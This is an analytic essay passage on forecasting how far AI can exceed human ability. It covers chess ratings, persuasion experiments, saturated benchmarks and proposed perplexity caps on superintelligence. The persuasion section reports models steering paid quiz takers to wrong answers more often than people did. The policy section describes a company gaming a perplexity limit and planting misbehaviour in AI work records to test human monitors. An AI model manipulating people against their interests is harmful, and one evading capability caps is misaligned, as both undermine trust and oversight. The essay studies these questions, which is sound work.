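Physical limits on computing do not solve the problem either, because they can be far above the limit of the task itself. If engineers could make computers a billion times faster, that would be about thirty doublings. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, a chess engine rated 3612 would reach between about 4500 and 5400, well above Regan's upper estimate of 4000 for perfect play. For research, nobody knows the limit of the task.

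Even placing the human level on a scale can be difficult. The AI Futures Project used to forecast automated coding from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers. They track the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 times to twice the normal speed counts as one doubling. This measure can keep rising past the level of the best programmer, but they still have to choose the value at which a company no longer needs people.

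### Whether AI should stop at human level

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one might expect them to level off at the ability of the people who wrote it, just as a perfect imitator of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess. Where outcomes are partly random, irreducible error may also keep a machine from improving much beyond the human level, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about forecasting.

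The imitation argument is wrong because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who publishes a measurement only has to copy it from an instrument, but a model that predicts the next number in the paper has to work out the result. Yudkowsky made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A good enough predictor would have to know things that no author knew. Training may not produce such a predictor, because a model could learn to give sensible odds on the number without learning any chemistry.

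Developers also train models on more than human text. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games.

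Imitating people limits AI more seriously where people also supply the correct answers, as in speech transcription and much of radiology. Reinforcement learning does not remove this limit if the same human judges provide the reward.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that does not depend on skill. They write in their guide that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Laws and human approval are examples. The argument is plausible for many uses of AI, but it concerns what people allow a system to do, while headroom concerns how well the system could do it. Persuasion is harder to classify because the resistance of the person being persuaded is both an outside limit and part of the task.

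### Persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition matters because changing what someone says in a survey is much easier than making them give something up.

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues showed political messages to 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those written by human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. The readers had nothing at stake, so the result shows that AI had caught up with trained persuaders at an easier task than persuading people who have something at stake.

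Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants earned money for correct answers on an online quiz. During the quiz, they chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants gave the answer the persuader argued for about 68 percent of the time with the model and about 60 percent with a person.

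The model was better than people at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. Following a wrong answer cost the quiz taker money, so this is evidence against the prediction. The evidence is limited because the human persuaders were paid but not trained, the sums were small, and the quiz takers did not know that they were acting against their interests. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is a different task. The headroom is at least 8 points, which is the model's lead over people. It is less than 40 points because some quiz takers know the answer and will not change it.

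Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages from 24 models of very different sizes in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. An observer could reasonably have concluded that persuasion was close to its limit.

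That limit applied to single written messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI conversations with nearly 77,000 people and found them considerably more persuasive than static messages. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. As in the high jump, performance that looked close to its limit under one technique rose when people changed the technique.

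*AI is not normal technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be, and the evidence has moved against it. Models much weaker than those of late 2026 have beaten paid amateurs and matched experts. The prediction could still be right about trained persuaders when the stakes are high, but researchers cannot ethically run the most direct test of that.

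### Tests that stop near the human level

Benchmark scores can level off while models still have room to improve, because few questions are left for them to get right. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Someone who looked only at MMLU would see a plateau from 2024 onwards, although models were still improving at other things.

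The same problem affects tests whose designers choose tasks that people can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard software.

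The score of under 1 percent showed how far models were behind people, but the score of 100 percent shows only that a model has caught up. The two November results also show that supporting software can account for a 30-point difference in score, so the date when a machine "reaches human level" depends on which software the tester allows.

Test designers can avoid this by choosing tasks that no person can finish or by measuring something that has no maximum near the human level, such as the number of moves a player needs to win with queen against rook. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* instead places models on a single scale, which Epoch uses to project the trend forward. Like an Elo rating, such a score can keep rising after an individual test has saturated. It measures how models compare with each other, but measuring how far they are from people requires a human score on the same scale.

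### Limiting the distance above people

Policy proposals now depend on measuring how far AI exceeds human ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

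Their suggested measure is perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

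perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

Unlike an Elo rating, perplexity doesn't depend on a pool of opponents, but it has no human level marked on it. Researchers could add one by repeating a 1951 experiment in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter. But a person's score would measure how well they guess letters, which is weak evidence of how good they are at physics or at running a company. A limit in perplexity is therefore a limit relative to earlier models, and someone would still have to translate it into a distance from human performance.

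Perplexity has a floor, too, because nobody can predict text perfectly. This floor is like irreducible error in forecasting, and nobody knows where it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged this problem. Without knowing where the floor is, a developer cannot tell whether a small improvement uses up most of the remaining headroom or hardly any of it.

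A model with better (lower) perplexity does not always give more correct answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues show mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) why perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Suppose each prediction is a choice between two tokens. One model always gives the correct token a probability of 60 percent, so its first choice is always right and its perplexity is 1.67. Another gives the correct token 90 percent in nine cases out of ten and 10 percent in the tenth. Its perplexity is better, at 1.38, but its first choice is wrong in one case out of ten.

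Perplexity can plateau while AI models keep improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage and from models that reason before answering. A forecast based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed nearly all the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

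Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov regards that as far from certain.

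Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the delay to find better training methods.

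Larsen and colleagues worry about the same stored-up progress, because a company could use it all at once when the limit loosened, and others could steal it before then. They also explain that a company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on ordinary text even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. They still favour the proposal as a starting point, since companies could add other limits later.

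Kaplan's objection matters most for a limit relative to people. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that two models with equal loss can be 22 points apart on a capability scale, and Ivanov puts the leading models' normal progress on that scale at 16.6 points a year. Measuring loss would therefore miss more than a year of progress. Altman and Brockman's post offers a better starting point, basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers could test this by planting known misbehaviour in records of AI work and counting how much of it human reviewers find. This would measure the gap between people and AI on the task the limit is meant to protect, without needing a general scale of intelligence.

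### A procedure for a flat human record

A forecaster who finds that the best people have performed at the same level for decades can proceed as follows.

1. Define the task and the measure. Decide which tools the people may use, and check whether the measure has a maximum close to their scores. If it does, find a different measure before treating the record as flat.
2. Look for a limit that does not depend on human opinion, such as a proof, the size of measurement error or the randomness of the outcome. If the limit equals the record, forecast no gap. Otherwise treat the distance between them as the largest possible gap, which may be much larger than the real one.
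3. Find out how people would have noticed a mistake that they all made, and how many different methods they have tried. If neither answer is reassuring, ignore the age of the record.
4. Plot machine performance on the same measure and extend the trend under at least two assumptions about its rate. Use the results to forecast a range of dates, and move some probability earlier in case someone finds a new method.
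5. Forecast the gap for a named date and a named kind of contest. If step 2 produced no limit, the range should include both no gap and a very large one, even if machines have already drawn level with people.
6. Once machines are ahead, check whether people improve by studying them and whether human advice still improves the machines' results. Revise the forecast of the gap if either answer is a surprise.
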